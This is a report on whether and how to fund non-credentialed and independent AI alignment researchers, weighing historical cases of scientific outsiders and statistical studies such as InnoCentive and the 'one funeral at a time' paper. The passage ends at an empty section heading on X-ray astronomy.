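# Non-credentialed and independently funded researchers in AI alignment: the evidence on outsiders and how to fund them

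## Who counts as an outsider, and what the funding choice is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes the goal as systems that do what people meant them to do, cause no damage in the process, and remain under human supervision and correction. Some of the work is experimental. For example, researchers test a model for deception and look for training methods that reduce it. The rest is theory, which may mean proving theorems about how an idealised agent would behave, or reasoning mostly informally about systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments need computing power and access to models, while theory needs much less and can be done at home.

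AI alignment research began outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article on the field's distance from academia, traces modern alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), around 2000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened his alignment centre at Berkeley in 2016, and until quite recently most academics regarded the field as fringe. Some people working in alignment still lack a doctorate, a research post or both, and donors have to decide whether to fund them. That decision depends on what such people have contributed, and on whether money does more good when it goes to them directly or when it helps talented people into universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

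### How alignment researchers get paid

Most alignment researchers have an employer. In a university, professors, who need a doctorate, set the direction, and doctoral students do much of the research. University pay is low by the field's standards. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The labs (companies that build frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) pay far more and own the models. Strong software engineers can get a job at a lab without a doctorate, but the vast majority of people who lead research have one, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

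Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also employ staff, using money from donors. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Perhaps the most prominent of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on advanced AI, including grants to universities and individual researchers.

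A fellowship is a fixed-term stipend for a person, often with a mentor and a cohort. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that doesn't require a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to roughly $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing.

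Funders also give grants, which they pay in advance, either for a project or to let someone work. From 2017 an obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations whose managers mostly had other jobs in the field. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Not all of that went to individuals. The fund closed in August 2026. Among the reasons its former head gave in Parikh (2026), *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, was that unusual grants, including some to individuals, were legally complex and took disproportionate time. The successor fund still supports individuals as well as organisations, typically with $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Lightcone Commons, a separate scheme that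 also accepts individuals, expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

John Wentworth's *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency* describes living on such grants. He quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. By the time he wrote the post, he was making about $90,000 a year, and each application took him about a day.

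### Four ways of being outside

"Outsider" can mean at least four things here. A credential outsider lacks the usual degree in the field, normally a doctorate. A disciplinary outsider trained in another field. An institutional outsider has no post at a university, company or established institute. A financial outsider lives on personal grants, savings or an unrelated job rather than the usual research salary.

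The popular picture of the lone amateur has all four at once, but real people seldom fit it:

- Yudkowsky, who never attended college according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, taught himself and founded an institute.
- Chris Olah left the University of Toronto after about a year and went on to research posts at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Who is Chris Olah?*
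- Steven Byrnes, who has a physics doctorate from Berkeley according to Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*, spent a year working full-time on alignment with a personal grant.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are outsiders only by discipline. They hold named chairs, and they won one of the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up.

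| Researcher | Doctorate | Background | Post | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Self-taught | The institute he founded | Donations to the institute |
| Olah, at Anthropic | No | A year of university mathematics | Lab | Company pay |
| Byrnes, in his grant year | Yes | Physics | None | Personal grant |
| Wentworth | No | Undergraduate study, then data science | None | Personal grants |
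| Bergemann and Morris | Yes | Economics | Yale and MIT | University salaries, plus a project grant |

Evidence about one kind of outsider does not carry over to the others. Olah's career gives a lab some reason to hire people without degrees, but gives a donor much less reason to pay people to work alone, because he did his best-known research on a salary, with colleagues and a company's computers. His early funding also complicates the example, because it worked partly as a credential. In 2012, when he had no degree, he received $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to do something other than college. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* he recalled that the adults in his life "totally came around" once he had the money.

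A person's status as an outsider can also change. Byrnes is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, so a survey would count him as an insider if it used his current position, but not if it used his position during the grant year. It makes sense to classify people by the position they held when they did the work.

The boundary of the field also changes over time. Harman and Dietrich (2013), in *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, the introduction to a book of historical cases, define outsiders by discipline alone, though they grant that there are many other ways to be one. They put Gregor Mendel and Louis Pasteur in a separate group, "Outsiders before the Inside", because biology was not yet a settled discipline that someone could be outside of. Early alignment has the same problem. Around 2000 there were no degrees in alignment, so its founder's lack of credentials means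 less than it would in a field such as chemistry.

"Independent" also has more than one meaning. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses the word for work outside the frontier labs, so a Yale professor counts as independent. Wentworth uses it much more narrowly, for people who are self-employed and have their own research agenda. His sense is the useful one for the funding question, so here an independent researcher is someone who sets their own research questions, has no research employer, and lives on grants, savings or other work.

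Some cases are borderline. An Anthropic fellow has some say over a project, but mentors pitch the ideas and the work has to match the company's priorities, so "independent" doesn't fit well. Adam Shimi, replying to Wentworth, explained that he received his grants through a French nonprofit, which dealt with his taxes and gave him a real contract (useful because self-employed people in France have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan). He should still count as an outsider despite looking like an employee on paper, because the nonprofit was his payroll service and not a research employer. Other people's opinions still matter to independent researchers. In *Job description for an independent AI alignment researcher*, a researcher in Kagoshima, Japan, wrote "nobody" beside "Reports To", and then added funders, mentors and people who give feedback in brackets.

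### The funder's question

The funding choice is about which channel would add the most with one more researcher or one more dollar, compared with what would have happened anyway. This is hard to determine because the effect of a grant is the difference between what the person did with it and what they would have done without it. The latter is the counterfactual, which nobody ever observes.

Byrnes's case shows why a grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Before his grant, Byrnes was already researching and blogging in time "squeezed between work and kids", so the grant added only the difference between a full-time year and another year of spare hours, which may still be large. He had first applied to the LTFF, which turned him down. Someone forwarded the application, and a few months later another source offered him money. If the LTFF had said yes, its managers could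 have claimed a year of his research as their achievement, though their grant would only have started him a few months earlier and left another donor with money for somebody else.

Someone funded through one channel would often have entered another. Lundin notes that applicants who cannot get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job. An independent grant may therefore replace a PhD, in which case it adds something only if the person does more alone than they would have done in the doctoral programme. Similarly, a lab that hires one applicant turns away the next best, so the gain from persuading a talented person to apply is the difference between the two applicants. That difference could be tiny, or very large if good applicants are few.

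Comparing funding channels by what one more researcher adds can also give a different answer from comparing them by what one more dollar adds. Suppose a $50,000 grant adds two units of useful research and a $200,000 nonprofit post adds four. The grant is then twice as good per dollar, but the post is twice as good per researcher. Which comparison matters depends on what is scarce. When Wentworth wrote, the field's main grantmaker was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. Lundin expects new AI fortunes to bring in much more money, and thinks the shortage is of organisations that can hire people and run projects. If so, the price of each channel matters less, and the best use of each capable person matters more. In a lab job, the company pays the salary, so a donor who wants more alignment researchers in labs pays only for whatever helps them get there.

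### Ten successes out of how many?

Another mistake is to study only the successes (selection on the outcome), which leaves the success rate unknown. Suppose a historian finds ten famous discoveries by outsiders. The success rate is one in ten if 100 outsiders tried and one in 10,000 if 100,000 tried, but the ten biographies would be the same in either case.

A funder paying $50,000 per attempt would spend $500,000 per discovery in the first case and $500 million in the second. Comparing outsiders with insiders also requires counting the insiders' failures. If one insider attempt in a hundred succeeds, the outsiders' success rate is ten times the insiders' in the first case and a hundredth of it in the second, and we can't tell from the ten biographies which case is true.

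Harman and Dietrich say openly that their book is about "the outsiders who made it in". They regret having no room for some who "got away", including the physicist-turned-biologist Max Delbrück, Herbert Simon, Isaac Asimov and Goethe, all of whom also succeeded. This selection is reasonable in a book about how outsiders contribute, but it means a funder can't use the book to estimate an outsider's odds of success.

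Counting everyone who took part removes this problem. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. These figures include fellows who didn't join, but they don't show how many of the fellows, who were all good enough to win a competitive place, would have found a job in AI safety without the fellowship.

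### What each kind of evidence can answer

Historical cases can show that outsiders have opened fields and, to some extent, how they did it, but not how often outsiders succeed. Statistical studies can estimate that rate if they count failures, but only for the kind of outsider they study. A result about chemists who solve biology problems may not apply to people without degrees.

Economic studies of grants, fellowships and prizes come closest to showing what would have happened without the funding. An economist can compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, assuming the two groups were otherwise similar. But these studies come from other fields, where applicants often already have doctorates and posts.

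Alignment's own research record is evidence from the right field, but people remember the results that caught on, and alignment researchers disagree strongly about which approaches are useful, so even the successes are disputed. Follow-up data on funded newcomers have the advantage that they can include people who didn't succeed, but they seldom include rejected applicants. This matters for judging credentials because, if funders accepted people without doctorates only when they were exceptional in some other way, doctorates could appear useless for predicting success among those funded and still help predict it among applicants.

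The evidence from sociologists and academic critics is mostly about whether anyone outside a small circle has checked the work and how much of it repeats what another field already knew, rather than how much researchers produce. A funder who counts papers or successful careers will not learn either of these things.

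## Historical cases of outsiders who opened scientific fields

Arguments for funding outsiders often start from history. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, which argues that science should make more room for outsiders, opens with the draper who first saw bacteria, the clockmaker who solved the problem of longitude and the musician who discovered Uranus. The essay counts as an outsider anyone who comes from another discipline, works outside established institutions or is still early in their career. Werner Heisenberg qualifies because of his career stage, although he already had a doctorate in physics when he developed the uncertainty principle at 25. This definition is so loose that almost any famous scientist would have been an outsider at some point.

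Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, Gregor Mendel, Alfred Wegener, Grote Reber, Max Delbrück and Peter Mitchell are all plausible examples of outsiders who opened or remade a field. They had less in common than the popular stories suggest, so it is useful to ask what each of them lacked.

### Leeuwenhoek and the Royal Society

Leeuwenhoek (1632–1723) discovered bacteria and many other single-celled organisms with microscopes he made himself in Delft. He had trained as a draper. Robertson (2023), in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, describes an ordinary education for a middle-class boy going into trade: school, some legal and business training with an uncle, then an apprenticeship with a rich Scottish cloth merchant in Amsterdam. He never went to university, but few people did then, and hardly anyone could make a living from science.

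Leeuwenhoek kept a shop, but much of his income came from other work. When he first saw microbes, in lake water in 1674, the city of Delft had been paying him for 14 years. According to *Leeuwenhoek as Camerbewaarder*, on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek, he got 314 guilders a year from 1660 for looking after the magistrates' chamber, including 54 for cleaning it and keeping the fire lit. The salary later rose to 400 guilders and continued until he died, long after someone else had taken over the work. He also qualified as a surveyor and inspected wine casks. According to The Low Countries (2024), his combined pay was 800 guilders a year, as much as the city secretary earned. *How did Leeuwenhoek support himself?*, also on Lens on Leeuwenhoek, lists statements from his last years that are lower, at 500 to 596 guilders each.

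Robertson thinks Leeuwenhoek's jobs involved real work, in which case he had something closer to a steady day job than a fellowship. Some biographers have treated the jobs as sinecures. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Was it a sinecure?* traces that idea to an 1875 biography whose author, a descendant of Leeuwenhoek's sister, wanted him to seem heroic.

Leeuwenhoek also had good connections. In 1673 the surgeon Regnerus de Graaf and the statesman Constantijn Huygens wrote to Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, to introduce him. According to *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015), Oldenburg published almost all of Leeuwenhoek's letters until one reported little animals swimming in lake water. He published three of the next twelve, none of them about the animals.

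These doubts were reasonable, because nobody else could see the animals and Leeuwenhoek refused to explain his methods. He sent eight testimonies from respectable witnesses, including a minister, a notary and a barrister. The Society asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to repeat the observations, but he failed. Robert Hooke, whose book on microscopy probably got Leeuwenhoek started, failed twice and then succeeded in 1677. Hooke showed the animals to the fellows and published his own method. The Society elected Leeuwenhoek a fellow in 1680. Lane thinks that without Hooke, people might easily have dismissed Leeuwenhoek as a charlatan.

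Leeuwenhoek's secrecy still did some damage. He discouraged the teaching of his methods, and his type of microscope fell out of use. Later scientists who could not match his lenses doubted what he had seen.

### Mendel and his abbot

Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, rejects most of the popular story in which Mendel, a lonely monk, discovers the laws of heredity in a monastery garden, nobody understands him, and his paper goes unread for 35 years. The journal that printed the paper had more than 300 subscribers, and major European research libraries had copies. Wilhelm Focke's compendium on plant hybrids discussed Mendel in 1881, three years before Mendel died, although *The dominant findings of a recessive man*, a medical article, repeats the claim that nobody cited him in his lifetime. Gliboff thinks the compendium later helped lead other botanists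 back to the paper.

Mendel had no degree, but he did have scientific training. He failed an examination for science teachers in 1850, but his examiners thought him ready for university. He then spent 22 months at the University of Vienna, taking courses in physics, chemistry, mathematics, zoology, botany and palaeontology (Fairbanks 2019, *Mendel and Darwin*). His monastery in Brno paid for his studies. He fell ill during a second attempt at the examination in 1856 and never qualified as a teacher, though he went on teaching.

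The monastery's abbot, Cyrill Napp, was an excellent sponsor and was himself interested in heredity. *Imre Festetics and the Sheep Breeders' Society of Moravia* (Poczai, Bell and Hyvönen, 2014) reports that he spoke on the subject at a sheep breeders' meeting in 1836 and later asked, "what is inherited and how?" Napp recruited Mendel, excused him from parish work for which he was too timid, and sent him to Vienna. According to *Mimush Sheep and the Spectre of Inbreeding*, he also built a greenhouse in the monastery garden in 1854, then added an orangery and a hothouse. Poczai and colleagues also say that Napp set Mendel to work on heredity, but this is harder to establish because so few of Mendel's papers survive.

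Mendel presented his pea experiments to Brno's Natural Science Society in 1865 and published them in 1866. Three botanists announced similar results in 1900 and credited him. Gliboff has a good explanation for the gap, which is that a well-informed reader in 1866 had little reason to see a breakthrough. Breeders and botanists already knew many cases that broke Mendel's rules, such as hybrids that bred true instead of splitting back into the parental types. Mendel discussed some of these himself, and his own string beans produced a range of flower colours where his rules predicted two.

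Historians still argue about this. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, reports that some see Mendel as ahead of his time and others see him as part of an older tradition of research on hybrids. More recent work places him in a local culture that mixed old and new science. If Gliboff is right, the 34-year delay is weaker evidence of prejudice against outsiders than people usually assume.

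Even small details of the Mendel legend need checking. Poczai (2026), in *Did Mendel breed mice?*, finds no evidence that Mendel ever joked that he turned from mice to peas because his bishop did not realise that plants also have sex, and traces the remark to a popular biography from 2000. Mendel was also a friar, not a monk, and his order expected its members to study, teach and take part in scholarly societies.

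### Four cases from the twentieth century

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. Works in Progress correctly describes him as having no formal background in geology, but he had a doctorate in astronomy, was teaching at the University of Marburg, and later became a professor at Graz. Many geologists thought the fossils found on opposite shores matched because of land bridges that had since sunk, although the essay says they had dismissed the matching patterns as coincidence. They also had a serious objection to drift, since the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. He died in 1930, and most geologists accepted drift only in the late 1960s, after sea-floor surveys had shown new crust spreading from mid-ocean ridges.

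Grote Reber comes closer to the popular picture. Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Labs, had detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s, but astronomers did little with the discovery. In 1937 Reber, a radio engineer with a bachelor's degree and a job in the Chicago radio industry, used his own money to build a dish more than nine metres across beside the family home in Wheaton, Illinois. His first two receivers picked up nothing from the sky, but the third, tuned to a longer wavelength, worked. Otto Struve, a leading astronomer who edited the *Astrophysical Journal*, published the results in 1940, and astronomers from nearby Yerkes Observatory came to look at the equipment. After the war, physicists who had worked on radar took up the subject, and radio astronomy grew quickly.

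Max Delbrück, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, became interested in biology through Niels Bohr while on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship in Copenhagen. Back in Berlin, he wrote a paper on mutation with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky. A second Rockefeller fellowship took him to the California Institute of Technology in 1937, where he joined Emory Ellis, who was already studying bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In 1939 the two published a method for measuring how these viruses multiply. Delbrück then taught physics at Vanderbilt University while building a network of phage researchers, who from 1945 trained newcomers at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory near New York. In 1952 two members of the network, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, used phages to show that DNA carries genetic information.

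Only some members of this group were physicists who moved into biology, though people often describe the whole group that way. Delbrück was a physicist, but Hershey had trained in chemistry and bacteriology. Harman and Dietrich's book on outsiders in the life sciences lists Salvador Luria among the physicists, although his degree was in medicine. The physicists brought new methods, and other members already knew how to work with living things.

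Peter Mitchell is the best case for leaving the university. He argued that cells make ATP, the molecule in which they store energy, by pumping protons across a membrane and letting them flow back. According to Works in Progress, he left Edinburgh University in the early 1960s because of illness and dissatisfaction, and set up a tiny laboratory in a manor house, where he had time to develop the idea. He won a Nobel Prize for it in 1978.

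Mitchell had a Cambridge doctorate in biochemistry and published the hypothesis in 1961, while he was still running a research unit at Edinburgh. So a university post supported the original idea, and the private laboratory later gave him the years he needed to develop and defend it. Family money paid for much of the laboratory's work. Jennifer Moyle, who had worked with him since Cambridge, joined him there and did many of the experiments. Other laboratories supplied some of the most persuasive evidence, including a 1966 experiment in which Andre Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe got chloroplasts to make ATP in the dark by changing the acidity around them.

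### What the outsiders lacked

The last column of the table gives the time from the first observation or publication until specialists had confirmed or widely accepted the work. These times are rough because specialists accept ideas gradually.

| Person | Training | Post during the work | Money | Links to insiders | Years to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeuwenhoek | School and the cloth trade | City official | City pay and business | De Graaf, Huygens, Hooke, the Royal Society | 3 (1674–1677) |
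| Mendel | 22 months at university, no degree | Friar and teacher | Monastery | Abbot Napp, Brno's Natural Science Society | 34 (1866–1900) |
| Wegener | Doctorate in astronomy | University and observatory posts | Salary | His father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen | About 55 (1912–late 1960s) |
| Reber | Bachelor's degree in engineering | Radio engineer | His own wages | Struve and the Yerkes astronomers | Under 10 (1940–late 1940s) |
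| Delbrück | Doctorate in physics | Research and teaching posts | Rockefeller fellowships, then salary | Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Ellis, Cold Spring Harbor | About 13 (1939–1952) |
| Mitchell | Doctorate in biochemistry | University, then his own laboratory | Salary, then largely family money | Moyle and former university colleagues | 17 (1961–1978) |

Of the six, only Leeuwenhoek had no scientific education. Mendel had nearly two years of university science, and the other four had degrees, three of them doctorates. But Leeuwenhoek, Wegener, Reber and Delbrück all lacked training in the field they changed. What they had learned elsewhere was often what the new field needed. Reber, for example, could build a sensitive receiver, which few astronomers could do. Harman and Dietrich likewise find that their biologists' earlier training in another subject usually laid the foundation for the move. The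 table is therefore much stronger evidence for people who change disciplines than for people without degrees.

Leeuwenhoek and Reber worked without an institution, as did Mitchell after he left Edinburgh. But Wegener and Delbrück had academic posts, and Mendel's monastery gave him an education, a greenhouse and colleagues who did science.

All six had useful contact with established scientists, though some did much of their work alone. Reber built his dish and observed the sky by himself, Leeuwenhoek kept his best methods secret, and Mendel probably did most of his crosses with little help. Delbrück built his career on collaboration, and Mitchell worked with Moyle.

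Harman and Dietrich's wider set of cases supports this. They think collaboration was crucial "almost across the board", and that several of their outsiders would not have got far without insiders who had complementary skills. Their main counterexample is Félix d'Herelle, who left school at 17, taught himself microbiology and had no patronage except a short commission from an Argentine minister to exterminate locusts. Even d'Herelle was working unpaid at the Pasteur Institute in Paris when he described bacteriophages in 1917.

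An insider sponsor or a learned society clearly mattered in four of the six cases: Leeuwenhoek, Mendel, Reber and Delbrück. Their role is less clear for Wegener and Mitchell. Wegener's academic posts supported him, but they were in other fields, and the geological societies that heard his theory mostly rejected it. Mitchell had money and didn't need a patron, but he still needed other biochemists to test his idea.

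Sponsors helped outsiders in two ways, by supporting their work and by getting it read, and some did only one. Napp supported Mendel for years but could not get botanists interested in the result. Struve found Reber readers but did not pay for his dish. Occasionally one person did both, as when Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles, arranged monthly stipends for the statistician R. A. Fisher and helped him publish an important paper on heredity that another journal had rejected. George Price, a chemist by training, got an honorary research post at University College London within an hour of walking in with an equation about natural selection, but he later needed the biologist Bill Hamilton to trick the editor of *Nature* into publishing it. A donor who funds an independent researcher today may also need to find someone who can get the work read.

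A sponsor's money did not always solve a researcher's problems with institutions. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation supported the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky at the University of Chicago, but the university still moved him between departments because neither biologists nor mathematicians thought he fit their field. He eventually founded his own journal.

### Outsiders before there was an inside

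Nobody had training in genetics when Mendel did his work. Harman and Dietrich count him among their "outsiders before the inside", people who worked before biology was a settled discipline, along with Pasteur, d'Herelle and the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about evolution. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck used the word "biology" in 1802, but societies, journals and university programmes took much longer to appear. Harman and Dietrich do not try to date when biology became a settled discipline.

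People can have relevant knowledge before a discipline exists. Plant breeders, hybridisers and academic botanists had studied heredity before Mendel, and Gliboff (2013), in *The Many Sides of Gregor Mendel*, argues that his experiments addressed questions these groups were already asking. Radio astronomy barely existed when Reber built his dish, but astronomy and radio engineering did, and he was a radio engineer. Of the six, Leeuwenhoek, Mendel and Reber best fit the category of outsiders who worked before a discipline existed. Wegener and Mitchell were arguing with well-established fields, and Delbrück entered genetics when it already had professors and journals, though molecular biology did not.

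The category fits alignment before about 2015 fairly well. Harman and Dietrich mention professional societies, journals and dedicated funding among the usual signs of a discipline. In 2010 alignment had Yudkowsky's institute, some donors and a lot of online discussion, but no journal or degree of its own and very little money for academics. That began to change in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave about $7 million to 37 research projects on AI safety. Russell's centre at Berkeley opened a year later.

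Yudkowsky was still an outsider to computer science, decision theory and philosophy, which were all relevant to the problem and had plenty of trained people, most of them working on something else. His example shows that someone without a degree could notice an important problem that the experts were neglecting. It is much weaker evidence that such a person would solve the problem better than experts who had started working on it.

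Today the category fits only parts of AI alignment. Labs have alignment teams, universities have research groups, and fellowships train newcomers. An outsider who wants to run experiments on frontier models now faces an established research community, much of it in companies. That position is closer to an amateur radio astronomer's in 1957, when the Jodrell Bank observatory in England had a 76-metre dish, than to Reber's in 1937. In some areas of theory, researchers still disagree about what a newcomer ought to study. A missing degree probably matters less there, although a theorist can still waste years by not knowing the relevant mathematics or philosophy.

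### The outsiders who left no record

These cases cannot give a success rate, because they were chosen for their success and failures are especially poorly recorded. Imre Festetics, a Hungarian count who bred sheep, published what he called "genetic laws of nature" in 1819, in a journal edited in Brno. He had noticed that traits of grandparents could disappear in one generation and return in a later one, a pattern Mendel would later explain with peas. Festetics had money, a family library of 90,000 volumes and an active society of fellow breeders. But he was studying wool, whose quality depends on many genes, and he had no way to separate their effects. Poczai and colleagues report that his work then remained obscure for more than 170 years.

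Even a count with a castle can vanish from the history of his subject, and a poor amateur can vanish much more easily. The failures we remember tend to be those of people who were famous for something else. After winning two Nobel Prizes, Linus Pauling founded his own institute and used it to pursue his research on vitamin C. Harman and Dietrich cite the institute as a sign that buying a home for free thinkers does not always produce the best results. Nobody knows how many less famous people spent their savings on similar projects.

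The other big problem is that some of the best examples predate professional science. Leeuwenhoek had no research career to turn down, so his success is little evidence about whether someone today should skip one. Four of the six worked in the twentieth century. All four had degrees, and all but Reber had doctorates. Reber chose a subject that almost nobody else was working on.

More recent outsiders tend to lack either a research employer or postgraduate training, but not both. In 2005 Eric Betzig and Harold Hess built a new kind of microscope in Hess's living room, using about $25,000 of parts from eBay. Betzig had no research employer at the time, but he had a doctorate and had worked at Bell Labs. Tu Youyou, who discovered the malaria drug artemisinin, had no postgraduate training, but she worked in a state laboratory in China. Works in Progress, which describes both cases approvingly,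 considers independent work still practical in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not a real alternative to institutional research in fields that need expensive equipment. By that standard, the historical case for funding people to work alone is better for alignment theory than for experiments on large models.

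## Statistical studies of outsiders and discovery

Unlike biographies, statistical studies can count some of the outsiders who failed, but their results conflict. Outsiders did well in a study of online research contests and in a study of fields that had lost a leading scientist. Studies of lone inventors and of scientists who change topic mostly found that they did worse. The results differ partly because the studies define outsiders differently, and partly because some look at typical results and others only at the best ones.

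### Solvers from other fields on InnoCentive

InnoCentive is a website where companies offer cash for solutions to research problems. The drug company Eli Lilly's internet incubator launched it in 2001. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted there. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. Anyone could register, the average prize was about $30,000, and the firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them.

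Up to 80,000 people were on the site during the study. Of these, 14,659 opened the full description of at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution, and 59 won a prize. The firms considered 49 of the problems solved. About 6% of the people who submitted a solution won, as did 0.4% of those who opened a description.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed everyone who had submitted, and 320 people gave complete answers. Solvers rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each extra step on this scale added about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of having won, which is substantial given that about 12% of the people in the survey had won. (Jeppesen and Lakhani call this a 3.3% increase in the odds, but their coefficients only fit a change in probability.)

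This is probably because a problem that is hard with one field's methods can be easy with another's. One firm could not work out whether an abnormality seen in its research was a sign of toxicity, even after consulting outside specialists. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods routine in her field. An aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an expert on delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist each won with a different approach to another problem, which was about delivering a food-grade polymer.

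The statistical evidence is weaker than the result's fame suggests. The effect of distance is barely significant at the 5% level, and is not significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani exclude the 36 people who worked in teams. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is plausible because the estimate barely changed. The measure of distance is also subjective, because solvers rated themselves after the contest, when winners may have remembered the problem as further from their field than it was. A more objective measure, whether the solver had listed the problem's discipline as an interest when registering, did not predict winning.

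Most of these people were also not working very far from their own fields. The average rating was 2.9, which falls inside the boundary of the solver's field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the advantage would reverse at greater distances, and that this doesn't show up in their data because people who thought a problem was too far from their field never entered. They also warn that firms may have preferred unfamiliar solutions because the familiar ones had already failed. If so, the finding would be much less relevant to problems that specialists have hardly tried.

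Jeppesen and Lakhani also treated women as outsiders, on the grounds that women have often been excluded from central positions in science. In their model, being a woman raised a submitter's chance of winning by 23 percentage points. But their counts for all 993 submitters show a much smaller gap: 9 of the 113 women won (8%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (6%). The survey exaggerated the difference because seven of the nine winning women answered it, compared with only 25 of the other 104. Women who opened a problem were also less likely to submit, so those who did may have been unusually confident in their solutions.

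Blind judging probably helped all these solvers. Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza (2017) point out in *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* that being an outsider frees people from a field's conventions but also deprives them of the credentials and contacts that would help get their ideas accepted. InnoCentive removed much of that obstacle because each firm specified in advance what a solution had to do. Donors rarely have such a test for unusual research proposals.

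### Who enters a field after its star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. The title comes from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who thought new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die.

Azoulay and colleagues took the papers each star had published as senior author in the last five years of the star's life. They used each paper's text and subject keywords to find closely related articles, and treated each resulting cluster as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They built 31,142 comparison subfields the same way from similar papers by stars who were still alive.

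Azoulay and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected subfields after the death with the change in similar subfields without such a death. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because activity in the affected subfields tended to peak about two years before the death and then decline, and the comparison subfields followed a similar curve.

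Suppose that people who had never worked with the star published 100 papers in a subfield before the death and 76 in an equal period afterwards. It looks as though the death drove them away. But if the number in comparable subfields fell from 100 to 70, then 70 is the best guess for what would have happened had the star lived, and the death increased their output:

(76 ÷ 100) ÷ (70 ÷ 100) − 1 = 8.6%

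The counts here are invented, but Azoulay and colleagues did find that publications by scientists who had never written a paper with the star rose by 8.6% after the star died. Publications by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%. The method assumes that both groups of subfields would have followed the same trend if nobody had died. This can't be tested directly, but their trends were similar before the deaths, and the results were similar for sudden deaths and deaths after a long illness.

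The new papers were also unusually good, at least judging by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the bottom three quarters for citations did not clearly change, but the number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13%, the number between the 95th and 99th by 26%, and the number in the top 1% by 38%.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. They mostly worked on the subfield's central questions, using newer ideas from elsewhere. But they were outsiders only in a narrow sense, which would include an immunologist who takes up a neighbouring problem in cell biology. The study could trace an author's background only if the person was on the faculty of a US medical school or had a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical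 research, so people with neither do not appear. Scientists publishing their first paper accounted for only about 1% of the articles.

The evidence for deliberate suppression is thin, although Works in Progress presents the result as a sign that powerful insiders suppress paradigm shifts. Only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Consistent with this, papers by outsiders rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4% in the rest. The newcomers also didn't usually overturn the subfield's accepted ideas. The star's collaborators may have had some power to keep people out, since the rise was smaller where they held more of the subfield's funding, but many of these comparisons are imprecise.

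It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because control by a few leaders could help a young field by giving it shared assumptions to build on. They also expect the pattern to differ between fields. Costly equipment tends to favour insiders, while fields in which people work alone may be easier to enter, and alignment has areas of both types.

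### The dispute over X-ray astronomy

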